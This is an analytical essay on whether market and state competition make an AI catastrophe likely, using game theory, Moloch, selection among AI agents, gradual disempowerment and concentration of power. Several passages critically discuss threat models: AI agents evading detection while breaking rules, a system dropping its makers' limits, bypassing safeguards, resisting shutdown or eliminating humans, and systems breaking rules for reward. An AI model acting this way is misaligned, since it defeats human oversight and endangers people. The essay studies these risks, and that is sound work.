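# Does Political Economy Make an AI Catastrophe Likely?

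## What the claim says and what could support it

Political economy is the study of how markets, firms, states and the distribution of power shape what gets done. Some writers use it to explain why the people who run the leading AI companies keep building a technology that they say could end in catastrophe. This has been happening since at least 2023, when Sam Altman of OpenAI and other executives signed a public warning about extinction. The New York Times, in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, remarked on the "unusual position" of people who ask for tighter rules on a technology they are racing to build.

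By late 2026 the warnings were blunter. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, researching how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls building AI too fast "reckless", but his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) also holds that not building it would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman asked for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and also called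 it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, sarcastically suggested that Altman could do something about it himself.

One explanation is hypocrisy. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, wrote on X that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and Axios reports that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory audits. Political economy offers a structural explanation, in which the outcome follows from actors' incentives, whatever their intentions. If that is right, replacing a cynical chief executive with a sincere one would change little. Amodei himself made an argument of this kind in January 2026. In a passage that appears in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he called AI "such a glittering prize"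 that civilisation finds it very difficult to restrain at all, which he called "the trap".

Many people accept that much. Some also believe that the pressures make catastrophe likely or inevitable, and a few believe that capitalism itself leads to human extinction. These claims go well beyond saying that there is a trap, and they need their own evidence.

### The basic terms

An externality is a cost that an actor's choice imposes on others. Suppose a company worth $500 billion can earn an extra $1 billion by cutting its safety tests and releasing a model two months early. The cut adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would cost the world $5 trillion, which is an expected cost of $5 billion. The company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is at most $0.5 billion, less than the $1 billion it gains. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had something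 like this in mind when he told the news agency AFP, in an interview carried by Black Belt News Network, that governments were letting private firms "play Russian roulette" with everyone on earth.

Competition does not have to work this way. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, give the example of drug companies, which compete fiercely but seldom by cutting safety. A drug company that skimps on testing bears much of the cost itself, because regulators can refuse approval, courts can award damages, and doctors prefer proven medicines. Grey and Segerie find that these mechanisms are mostly missing in AI.

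In a collective-action problem, each actor does what is best for itself, and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Security research is an example. Every AI company gains when a rival works out how to protect its models from theft, and every company would rather the rival paid for the work. If they all wait, too little of it gets done. Insiders give the example of speed. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, signed a statement asking for the option to buy time. The statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure".

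Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the problem precise. In a game with two developers, each can race, developing AI as fast as possible, or pace, developing it only as fast as safety work can keep up. The made-up numbers below show how good each outcome is for one developer, and the same numbers apply to the rival with the roles reversed.

| | The rival paces | The rival races |
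|---|---|---|
| **The developer paces** | 3 | 0 |
| **The developer races** | 4 (prisoner's dilemma) or 2 (trust dilemma) | 1 |

If a developer gets 4 by racing while its rival holds back, racing is better whatever the rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both developers therefore race and get 1 each, though both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual racing is its only equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices from which neither developer gains by changing its own choice alone. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, describes a version of the same structure between states that build up arms, where each has a reason to arm whatever the other does, mutual restraint would benefit both, and no authority above them can enforce a deal.

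If the 4 is replaced with a 2, a developer that is sure its rival will pace prefers to pace too, and the game becomes a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. It has two equilibria, one where both pace and one where both race, and which one comes about depends on trust. If the developer thinks its rival will pace with probability *p*, pacing is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so pacing is better when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 1 + 3*p*, always one more than pacing, so racing is better however much the developer trusts its rival.

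Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends on what a developer expects to gain by racing while others hold back. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous, even for the winner, that the trust dilemma is the better model. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues likewise argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium. Axios, however, calls the situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma" in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

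Public statements seldom show which game it is. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause", Axios reported. That is a good reason to race in both games. The games differ in whether Washington would keep racing if it knew that Beijing had stopped, which Bessent's remark does not address.

### Three claims that people run together

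Arguments about competition and AI tend to slide between three claims:

- Competition raises the risk of catastrophe.
- Competition, or capitalism, is the main cause of the risk.
- These pressures make catastrophe more likely than not.

The three claims need different evidence. To show that competition raises the risk of catastrophe, we only need to know the direction of its effect. To show that competition is the main cause, we also need to know the size of that effect and compare it with the other causes, such as the technical difficulty of alignment. To show that catastrophe is more likely than not, we need to estimate its total probability from all causes.

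| Risk without competition | Risk with competition | Does competition raise the risk? | Is it the main cause? | Does it make catastrophe more likely than not? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | Yes, threefold | Yes, 2 of the 3 points | No |
| 10% | 60% | Yes, sixfold | Yes, 50 of the 60 points | Yes |
| 55% | 60% | Yes, slightly | No, 5 of the 60 points | No, it already was |

In the top row, the risk has tripled and competition accounts for most of it, but catastrophe is still very unlikely. A 3% chance of human extinction would be an excellent reason to act, even though it isn't a prediction that extinction will happen.

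Real people hold these different positions. Amodei accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but Grey and Segerie list his estimate of the probability of doom as 10 to 25%, well short of even odds. They list the estimate of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, as above 95%, but he puts much less weight on incentives than that estimate might suggest. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the theory that each person's private incentives push everyone towards destroying the world, and calls this sort of explanation "somewhat overdoing things". So a very high estimate of the risk isn't evidence that the person who holds it blames competition.

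Competition might lower some risks while raising others, so a fair test must count both effects before concluding that it raises risk overall. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's good practices to win staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that after a few such messages those companies take much more interest in the practice. Amodei is an executive with a stake in the answer, and he concedes that the race to the bottom is "very real". OpenAI adds that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, which is a danger in its own right.

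A level of risk also means little without a time period. The hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. If the 1% and 3% in the table were constant annual hazards, the total probability of catastrophe would pass one half after 69 and 23 years respectively. Even a small hazard makes catastrophe almost certain eventually if it never falls, so writers who call catastrophe inevitable need to show that the hazard persists. Amodei denies that it must, arguing that the choices of builders and governments change the odds. He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster.

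### What counts as a catastrophe

From here on, "catastrophe" means human extinction, permanent loss of human control over the future, or harm on the scale of a collapse of civilisation. These outcomes are very different, and an argument that one is likely may not apply to the others. A company losing control of a model for a week would not count as permanent loss of human control over the future.

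Grey and Segerie define the terms differently. They call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population, spreads widely and still allows recovery, and existential when humanity could never regain its full potential. By these definitions, a collapse followed by rebuilding is catastrophic, while a permanent dictatorship is existential even if most people survive it. The threshold for a catastrophe is loose, since one of their examples is the 1918 influenza pandemic, which by their own figures killed 50 to 100 million people, at most about 6% of those then alive.

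Company statements often use "catastrophe" for events much less severe than a collapse of civilisation. Amodei writes of "catastrophic damage" from a more capable swarm of misaligned AI agents, and his example is a swarm that takes over the internet and does hundreds of billions of dollars of harm. That would be one of the worst industrial accidents in history. If a study found that competition makes such accidents more common, a further argument would have to connect them to extinction.

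### Who is competing

In December 2026, American AI companies, led by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are competing with a larger and more changeable group of Chinese companies, and each side has its government behind it. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, sets America's three "frontier champions" against a rotating cast of dozens in China. Many of the Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative. Estimates of the gap vary with the measure. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining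 Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A Mozilla report puts the lag of Chinese open-weight models at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, while China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a performance gap of about 3%. VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* (2026) reports newer tests by the firm Artificial Analysis in which the Chinese models may be further behind than such estimates suggest. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, quotes President Trump's view of the contest, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", and cites a Goldman Sachs figure of more than $7 trillion of spending on AI over five years. Mills also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations in the trillions.

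### What different kinds of evidence could show

The kinds of evidence that bear on the argument differ in whether they show the direction of competition's effect, its size, or the level of risk. Theory can give reasons to expect a direction. Formal models make those reasons exact, but the sizes they produce depend on the payoffs the modeller chose, as in the choice between a 4 and a 2 above. Experiments with people and with language models can measure a size directly, though the players have little at stake. The conduct of AI companies and the attempt to slow development in late 2026 are evidence about the real actors, but nobody can observe the same companies without rivals.

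Historical comparison adds evidence from other industries, arms races and treaties, but it requires an argument that those cases resemble AI. Polycrisis analysis studies crises that are causally entangled and so do more harm together than they would separately. It can trace how a moderate AI failure might grow into a large one, but not how often that would happen. Only forecasts put a number on the level of risk directly. Grey and Segerie collect estimates ranging from 0% to 99.9% and note that forecasters have no standard method for producing them.

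## Theory: how competition could lead to catastrophe

### Meditations on Moloch

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gave the theory its best-known form in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Moloch is an ancient god associated with child sacrifice. Alexander takes the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and applies it to any system in which people following their own incentives collectively produce a result nobody wants.

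One of his examples is an island of rats. At first food is plentiful and the rats have time to make art. They multiply until the island is full, and from then on some of each generation starve. A group that gives up art and spends the time looking for food loses slightly fewer members, so its share of the population grows until no rat makes art any more. The rats don't need to be selfish or to dislike art for this to happen. The general argument has four steps:

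1. Actors compete for something, such as food, profit or military power.
2. Some of them find that they can compete better by giving up something valuable that doesn't help them compete.
3. Those who give it up grow, while those who keep it shrink or copy them.
4. Everyone ends up in roughly the same relative position as before, but without the valuable thing.

The third step can be fast or slow. Suppose companies that neglect safety start with a tenth of the market. If they gain 5% a year on the careful companies, they need 45 years to reach half of the market. If they gain 50% a year, they need less than six. The argument implies that careless companies gain market share, but how quickly they do so has to be measured.

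Alexander also explains why human life is mostly better than life on the full island. Resources are often plentiful. Bodies have limits, so even a slave owner who cared only about output would have to let slaves eat and sleep. Companies and politicians win partly by giving customers and voters what they want. People also use laws and customs to stop each other from making everyone worse off.

Alexander expects technology to weaken all of these restraints. A coffee plantation has to offer wages that pickers will accept, but once a robot can pick coffee more cheaply, the owner no longer needs to attract them. He thinks this process ends with the loss of everything people value unless they make an extraordinary effort to prevent it. His remedy is a superintelligence that shares human values and is strong enough to suppress all competition. This would remove the danger of competition but create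 a new one, because nobody could challenge such a power.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* calls this too pessimistic and suggests that niceness can win if people are 95% selfish instead of 100%. Whether that helps depends on how much slack the competitors have. On the full island, a rat that spends 5% of its time on art still loses to one that spends none, but a company with healthy profits can spend 5% of its revenue on safety for years without going bankrupt.

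### The argument that extinction is inevitable

In 2025 a pseudonymous writer turned the same logic into a prediction about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason as well as people in every field. A. Nobody, in *Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction*, calls humanity's loss of control over AGI "the deterministic unfolding of cause and effect". The author later told readers that the title was partly there to catch the eye and that the real culprit is competition in general. The essay and the author's replies rest on five premises:

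1. Some company or government will always defect from an agreement to hold back.
2. One unsafe AGI is enough.
3. Safety always costs speed or performance, so reckless developers beat careful ones.
4. A sufficiently capable system will drop the limits that its makers gave it.
5. Such a system will eliminate or control humans, because some of them might try to switch it off.

Whether somebody defects depends heavily on how many actors are able to. If each developer has a 95% chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all of them keep it is 77% with five developers and 8% with fifty. These figures assume that the developers decide independently, which they wouldn't if one law or chip supplier constrained them all. The writer A. Nobody thinks that the number of possible defectors is very large, because AI development "can happen in a basement with enough computing power". A book version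 of the argument, *The Competitive Engines of AGI-Induced Extinction*, concedes that the infrastructure is still "extremely resource intensive" but predicts that this will change. Until then, only a few organisations can defect at the frontier, and *The Tragedy of Productivity* points out that outsiders can partly observe the chips and data centres those organisations need.

The author rejects the agreements on the ozone layer and nuclear weapons as encouraging precedents. Manufacturers had a substitute for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and nobody wants a nuclear war, but everybody wants the advantage that AGI would bring. This is a good reason to expect a harder negotiation, but it doesn't show that every possible agreement would fail.

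One unsafe AGI is enough to cause a catastrophe only if it can overpower everyone else, including people with powerful AI systems of their own. This is hard to reconcile with the claim about defectors, because the most likely defector from a well-policed agreement is a small project working in secret, which is also the project least likely to have the most capable system. *The Competitive Engines of AGI-Induced Extinction* avoids this problem by assuming that AI will repeatedly improve itself, so that a single escape becomes irreversible. If AI improves more slowly, defenders have time to respond.

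Some safety measures improve an AI model's performance. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI trained a small language model on human feedback, a technique that came partly out of safety research. People preferred its answers to those of a model more than 100 times larger that had not had this training. But other safety measures, such as waiting months for an outside evaluation, slow developers down, and the argument requires only that some of the important ones have drawbacks like this.

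The best objection was to the fourth premise, A. Nobody's claim that an AGI would modify or abandon any goal that got in the way of efficiency. A reader asked what the system would be efficient *at*, since efficiency is meaningless unless at least one goal survives. A system that pursues a goal also has a reason to keep it, because a future version with a different goal would do less to achieve the present one. For example, a chess program designed to win would win fewer games if it rewrote itself to prefer losing.

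The author replied that efficiency meant efficiency at the given task. *The Competitive Engines of AGI-Induced Extinction* accordingly puts more weight on reinterpretation, where the system follows its instructions in a way their writers never intended. This danger is more plausible, but it comes from the difficulty of specifying goals, so a monopolist would face it too. Competition makes it worse only by leaving developers less time to find mistakes.

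The same reader was fairly confident that AI smarter than humans would leave humanity no longer in charge, but much less confident that humans would die out, because evolution often leaves older forms of life alive in some niche. The author answered that over 100 or 10,000 years an AGI would save enormous resources by not looking after people, so it would be very unlikely to keep them. This assumes that the system puts no value on people at all. A. Nobody also argues that even a benevolent AGI would have to act against humanity, since it must survive in order to help. That argument requires humans to be dangerous enough to be worth eliminating but too weak to prevent it. A system that much more capable than humans could probably protect itself in milder ways, such as keeping backup copies. Permanent loss of human control counts as a catastrophe here even if everybody lives, so the reader's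 objection weakens the prediction of extinction more than the prediction of catastrophe.

Even if all five premises are likely, catastrophe is far from certain. If each premise had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be 59%. At 80% each, it would be 33%. Either figure would be terrifying, though neither is the total risk, because catastrophe could also come about in other ways.

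A. Nobody also cites ChatGPT as support, saying it found "very few flaws" in the argument. A commenter replied that a language model's answers reflect how its user has framed the discussion, and reported similar long conversations that started from slightly different premises and concluded with coexistence between humans and AGI. The commenter also suggested that people could redirect competition to help humanity survive. A. Nobody answered that once some AGI can win by bypassing its safeguards, someone will let it, whatever the rules of the contest, which again assumes that someone will always defect.

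### Neglected safety

Most of this debate concerns one route to catastrophe, in which a developer in a hurry loses control of what it builds:

1. A developer expects to lose money or power if its rivals move faster.
2. It skips tests or safeguards that would take time.
3. It therefore deploys a system with a dangerous fault that the extra work would have found and fixed.
4. The system has enough ability and access to prevent people from correcting it.
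5. People never regain control.

The danger from competition depends on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, hurried developers will probably succeed anyway. If a few more months of work would make the difference, the race could turn a small risk into a large one. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence and nobody will for decades, a few extra months won't help, and competition matters mainly because it stops developers from waiting until somebody does know.

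The fourth step also depends on choices made outside the AI companies. A badly designed system in a laboratory has fewer ways to do permanent harm than the same system running a power grid. Competition among the companies and armed forces that use AI could push them to give it that kind of control early, even if its developers were careful.

### Selection among AI systems

Catastrophe might happen without any one bad accident. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies evolutionary theory to populations of AI systems. Natural selection requires variation, some retention of traits from one generation to the next, and differences in how well variants spread. AI plausibly meets these conditions because companies use many different systems, new systems resemble their predecessors, and buyers copy some designs much more than others. The pace of selection depends on how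 long a generation lasts, and AI generations could eventually take minutes.

He then argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. In his illustration, one company tells its agents not to break the law, and a less responsible one tells its agents not to get caught breaking it. The second company's agents have more options and make more money, so other companies adopt similar agents. Meanwhile, managers who have seen no errors for months stop checking the agents' work and give them wider powers.

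The argument depends on what "selfish" means. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on the argument, uses the word for traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. One of its examples is an AI that helps people develop more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. A coding assistant could do that while faithfully following every instruction. Hendrycks draws the stronger conclusion that influential agents will have no motivation to cooperate with humans. Selection for useful products could easily produce AIs that are selfish in the first sense without removing their motivation to cooperate.

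It also matters who does the selecting. People bred dogs from wolves over thousands of years, and most dogs are friendly to people because breeders kept the friendly ones. People can do the same with AI systems as long as they choose which ones to copy. But they can select only for what they observe, so an agent that deceives them undetected has an advantage over one that gets caught. And if AI systems take over the design of later systems, people will no longer be doing the selecting. This transfer of control over development is more worrying than selection itself.

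Law can change which agents are fittest. Hendrycks recognises this when he says that the less scrupulous agent will risk getting caught "if the fines do not exceed the profits". Suppose breaking a rule earns a company $1 million and regulators catch one violation in ten. Any fine above $10 million makes the law-abiding agent more profitable. If the company can hide nearly all of its violations, or can go bankrupt instead of paying, no realistic fine will be large enough.

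### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe another slow route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), and theirs doesn't require AI systems to be selfish in any sense:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute, and organisations that refuse to use it fall behind.
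3. Organisations that need people less have less reason to serve them.
4. Losses in one area make losses in others harder to resist. People with less income have less political influence, and a government that needs them less is slower to protect their income.
5. Eventually people are too weak to reverse the process.

This is the same process as in Alexander's coffee plantation example, on the scale of a civilisation. It can happen even if every decision is sensible for whoever makes it and no AI system rebels.

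The second step looks strong wherever AI is better and cheaper. The third is less certain. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they do well in many rich democracies because they vote and own property. Oil states are a partial test, since a government funded by oil needs little from its citizens. Many are authoritarian, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions built while people still had bargaining power can apparently outlast some of the conditions that produced them. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that nobody has tested those institutions in a world where the state needs almost no one, even as soldiers or police.

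Another objection is that well-aligned AI would help ordinary people notice the danger and organise against it. Citizens with AI advisers as good as a minister's would be better placed to do this than most citizens have ever been. But understanding a collective-action problem doesn't solve it. A worker can know that automation is weakening workers as a group and still gain by using AI to keep a job for another year.

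### Concentrated power

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) asks who will control the people who control AI. He describes a scenario in which AI remains under human command, but most people sink into poverty and may even be exterminated. He presents this as a tail risk, a terrible outcome that may be unlikely.

He gives four reasons why AI might not resemble earlier automation. It replaces thinking, which is what displaced workers used to move into. It can do very many kinds of work. A few companies can supply it to the entire world, and its military importance gives governments a reason to protect those companies. Three mechanisms could then amplify its effects:

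1. Rivalry between states and a desperate need for growth lead governments to exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies buy up much of the economy, become part of the security state, and can punish a country by cutting off its access to AI.
2. Elites no longer need other people as workers or soldiers. They have less reason to pay for public education, and none to support a basic income for those who lose their jobs.
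3. People who expect to lose to AI invest less in learning, and have fewer successful humans to learn from. Human productivity collapses.

The first mechanism depends on what Carvalho calls a "moat", meaning protection from competitors who could otherwise catch up cheaply. Chinese developers trail the American leaders by months, and some give their models away, so the leaders' models seem to have little protection. The data centres that run them could be better protected, since few companies can afford to build at that scale. Carvalho notes that the other two mechanisms would work without a moat.

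The weakest step in the argument is from neglect to extermination. An elite that doesn't need other people has one less reason to support them, but that isn't a reason to kill them. If AI makes goods very cheap, supporting everybody would cost the elite little. An intermediate outcome, in which most people lose all political power and live on whatever their rulers choose to give them, requires fewer assumptions. If it were permanent, it would arguably be a catastrophe too, although some humans would still be in control.

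In this account, competition between states leads to too little competition between companies, so Carvalho sees competition policy as a critical tool. Someone worried about neglected safety might instead want fewer developers, with less pressure on each. *The Tragedy of Productivity* finds the same conflict in the extreme case of a single worldwide AI project, which would end the race but might also give its controllers permanent power over everyone else. "Competition causes catastrophe" is therefore too crude a summary of these theories, and a policy that blocks one route to catastrophe can open another.

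### How competition could make AI safer

The opposing theory starts from the fact that companies compete for customers and researchers who can go elsewhere. A business doesn't want an AI agent that deletes its files or invents figures for its accounts. A developer whose agents do this less often can charge more, and its rivals then have to improve. Researchers are scarce, so they can refuse to work for a reckless company. Courts can make such a company compensate victims, and insurers can charge it higher premiums. If these pressures are strong enough, competition produces the "race to the top" that Amodei hopes for.

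Nobody has to organise such a race. A reader of *Meditations on Moloch* suggested how it might work in science, where Alexander had described researchers as trapped by poor statistical methods. Any scientist can praise colleagues who are a little stricter than average and criticise those who are a little laxer. Scientists then benefit from being slightly stricter, so more of them do it and the average rises. Customers and job applicants could treat AI companies the same way.

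Insurance could make a company pay for the risk it creates, but only up to the amount of damage an insurer can cover. In the earlier example, a company earned $1 billion by cutting its tests and imposed an expected cost of $5 billion on the world. An insurer responsible for all of the damage would charge at least $5 billion for the extra risk, so the company would keep its tests. But the accident in the example costs $5 trillion, which no insurer could pay. A real policy would have a much lower limit, so the premium would reflect only part of the risk.

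The pressures differ greatly from one kind of harm to another:

| Harm | Who suffers | Can buyers judge the risk in advance? | Who can make the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a customer's files | The customer | Often, from trials and reviews | The customer, by suing or leaving |
| A chatbot helps a criminal defraud a stranger | The stranger | Seldom | Courts and regulators, if they can trace it |
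| A system causes a $5 trillion accident | The public | Hardly | Courts, up to what the company owns |
| People permanently lose control of AI | Everyone | Hardly | Nobody |

The market protects least against the catastrophes in the last two rows. Defenders of the theory can answer that small and large failures may have the same causes. An agent that ignores a customer's instructions about files might also ignore an instruction to shut down, so a company that fixes the first problem for commercial reasons may reduce the risk of the second. How much it reduces that risk depends on whether training removes the tendency to ignore instructions or only its visible signs. If training removes only the signs, customers will reward systems that only seem safe, and competition could make hidden faults harder to find.

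Staff may also lose leverage over AI companies, a small-scale form of gradual disempowerment. Researchers can restrain an employer only while it needs them, and as AI takes over more of the research, their resignations would harm the company less.

### When each effect should win

*The Tragedy of Productivity* lists five conditions for the kind of coordination failure that the pessimists describe:

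1. At least two actors decide independently, and none can solve the problem alone.
2. Each chooses between holding back and pressing ahead, and pressing ahead harms the others.
3. Pressing ahead pays each actor better, whatever the others do.
4. Every actor would be better off if all held back than if all pressed ahead.
5. Something obstructs enforcement, such as the lack of a common authority or the difficulty of checking who complies.

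If conditions 3 and 4 both hold and the game is played once, the only equilibrium is for every actor to race, even though they would all prefer that everyone show restraint. If the actors are identical, both conditions are also necessary for this outcome. Condition 5 helps explain why the actors can't simply sign a contract committing them all to restraint.

Condition 3 determines whether competition becomes a race to the bottom or a race to the top. In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, racing is always worth one point more than pacing. Suppose that customers, staff and insurers together add a reward of *r* points for pacing. If *r* is greater than 1, pacing is better whatever the rival does, so self-interest alone leads both developers to pace. In the trust dilemma, a developer with no such reward paces only if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to pace too. Even a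 small reward lowers this threshold, to (1 − *r*)/2, so a reward of half a point lowers it to 25%.

When actors differ, cooperation can fail even if one of them would gladly cooperate. *The Tragedy of Productivity* gives an example with two players. One prefers to hold back if the other does, but the other always does better by racing. The first player can foresee this and races too, so the only equilibrium is one that both dislike. This is a rigorous version of the fear that someone will always defect. It holds only when the best response to a racing rival is to race, which a large enough reward for holding back would change.

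*The Tragedy of Productivity* describes the incentive to press ahead with AI as "argued, not derived", and allows that the real problem may be one of assurance, as in the trust dilemma. Condition 4 is also open to doubt, because a developer that expects to win might prefer the race to any agreement. The paper gives three reasons why a likely winner should still want restraint: a disaster would hit the winner too, nobody knows in advance who will win, and rivals may soon copy the winning technology. These reasons would persuade only a developer that takes the danger seriously. But a developer that takes it very seriously also has less reason to race when rivals are holding back, which makes a trust dilemma more likely. The pessimists' argument therefore requires developers to fear catastrophe enough to prefer that everyone hold back, but not so much that they would stop racing if their rivals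 did.

Measurements could settle some of this. *The Tragedy of Productivity* accepts that it would count against the analysis if a firm that held back alone earned more than it would have by expanding, or if estimates of AI developers' risk-adjusted payoffs didn't meet the conditions. The paper doesn't estimate those payoffs.

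## Theory: capitalism, state rivalry or competition of any kind

Theories about competition can be vague about who has to be competing. Some writers blame capitalism for the danger from AI, and some blame rivalry between states. Others think any competition would be enough, even between officials of a single world government. AI may also be so hard to control that a careful developer with no rivals could still fail.

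These answers lead to different policies. The table shows what we should expect if each were the main cause.

| Main cause | What would lower the risk | A planned economy | A worldwide monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | Public ownership, or laws that make companies pay for the risks they create | Much safer | Safer only if it doesn't have to make a profit |
| State rivalry | Agreements that governments can verify | No safer while other states compete with it | Safer |
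| Competition of any kind | Rules that bind everyone who could gain by cutting corners | No safer if officials compete for budgets and promotion | Safer only if its own teams don't compete |
| The difficulty of alignment | Safety research, and time to do it | No safer, unless planners wait for a solution | No safer, unless its managers wait for a solution |

### Capitalism

Garrison Lovely (2024), in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a cover story for the American socialist magazine *Jacobin*, argues that companies seeking profit will keep pushing ahead and impose risks on everyone else without their consent. This can happen even if their leaders aren't greedy. One developer told Lovely that the leaders of the top AI companies expect AI to make money unnecessary and seek profits mainly to raise funds. But they need investors to pay for computing power, and those investors press for more profit,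 so a company can start with a charitable mission and end up behaving much like any other.

OpenAI is Lovely's main example. In November 2023 its nonprofit board, which had a legal duty to humanity rather than to investors, fired Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and Altman returned within a week. Lovely reports that the board fired Altman because it distrusted him, not because of an immediate concern about safety, so investors weren't overruling a safety decision. But the episode suggests that a nonprofit board has little power over a company that depends on outside money.

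Lovely also argues that an AI that could do any job without wages, rest or a union would be the perfect employee. Ajeya Cotra, who then researched AI risk at the foundation Open Philanthropy, told him that a maximally efficient market economy would end up without humans, because humans are inefficient at making money. His later book, *Obsolete*, treats the replacement of workers as a problem of political economy, according to Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026). In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick expects a form of gradual disempowerment in which AI weakens democracy by concentrating capital. Despite the title, most people could survive that outcome.

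Feng Xiang, a law professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thought in 2018 that a planned economy would do better than a market one. In a passage that appears in Quillette's *Will AI Spell the End of Capitalism?* (2022), he predicted that AI under market forces would produce mass unemployment and an oligopoly of "data billionaires", whereas AI could finally make a planned economy work and share the wealth fairly. Planning might solve the problem of distribution, but planners who relied on AI to allocate a whole country's resources would be giving it the kind of power that makes a misaligned system dangerous.

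Lovely titles one section "Capitalism Makes It Worse" and ends by saying that "it's capitalism versus humanity". His evidence supports the first claim much better than the second. He gives good reasons to think that the need for returns pushes companies to hurry, but he doesn't compare them with developers under any other system.

### Critics of capitalism who doubt extinction

Many people on the left accept most of this account of the industry but don't believe that AI will kill everyone. *Is AI going to kill us all?* (Wittekindt, 2026), an article for the Revolutionary Communist International, describes AI models as the product of humanity's collective labour, which a handful of monopolies took without paying. Wittekindt was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic two weeks earlier and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon is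 most afraid of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes AI more intelligent. Wittekindt says this "remains an impossibility" with today's technology. In his view, progress has come from training ever larger models on ever more human work, and bottlenecks strictly limit its speed.

This contradicts Coxon less than it seems to, because Coxon also says that current models can't cause extinction. The two mainly disagree about the models of the next few years. AI already contributes to its own development. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI coding agents have a crucial role in AI engineering and that developers use AI systems to train other AI systems. This process may never become explosive. How far it can go is a technical question, and we can't settle it with a theory about who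 owns the machines.

Other socialists say the real danger is AI's owners. Diario Socialista headlined a 2026 article *La IA no nos va a matar; sus dueños, puede que sí* ("AI is not going to kill us; its owners might"). Morley (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that machines already enslave people under capitalism. Carvalho's scenario, in which an elite exterminates everyone else, is an extreme version of this fear, and better alignment wouldn't prevent such an extermination.

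In *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), Richard Seymour explains the warnings differently. He thinks talk of extinction makes AI look powerful enough to deserve enormous investment, though he doesn't accuse Coxon or Evan Hubinger of lying. He calls this "criti-hype", a term for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. He also argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. Researchers can describe its regular behaviour as pursuing a goal, but he says they then treat that goal as a real cause, one that could give rise to further goals such as not being switched off.

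A thermostat still heats the room even if we deny that it has a goal. In reply to a similar objection, Rendall and colleagues argue that AI systems can behave strategically whether or not they are conscious, and they cite systems that knowingly broke rules in pursuit of reward. A system that reliably gets around obstacles endangers people who stand in its way, whatever we call the thing that drives it.

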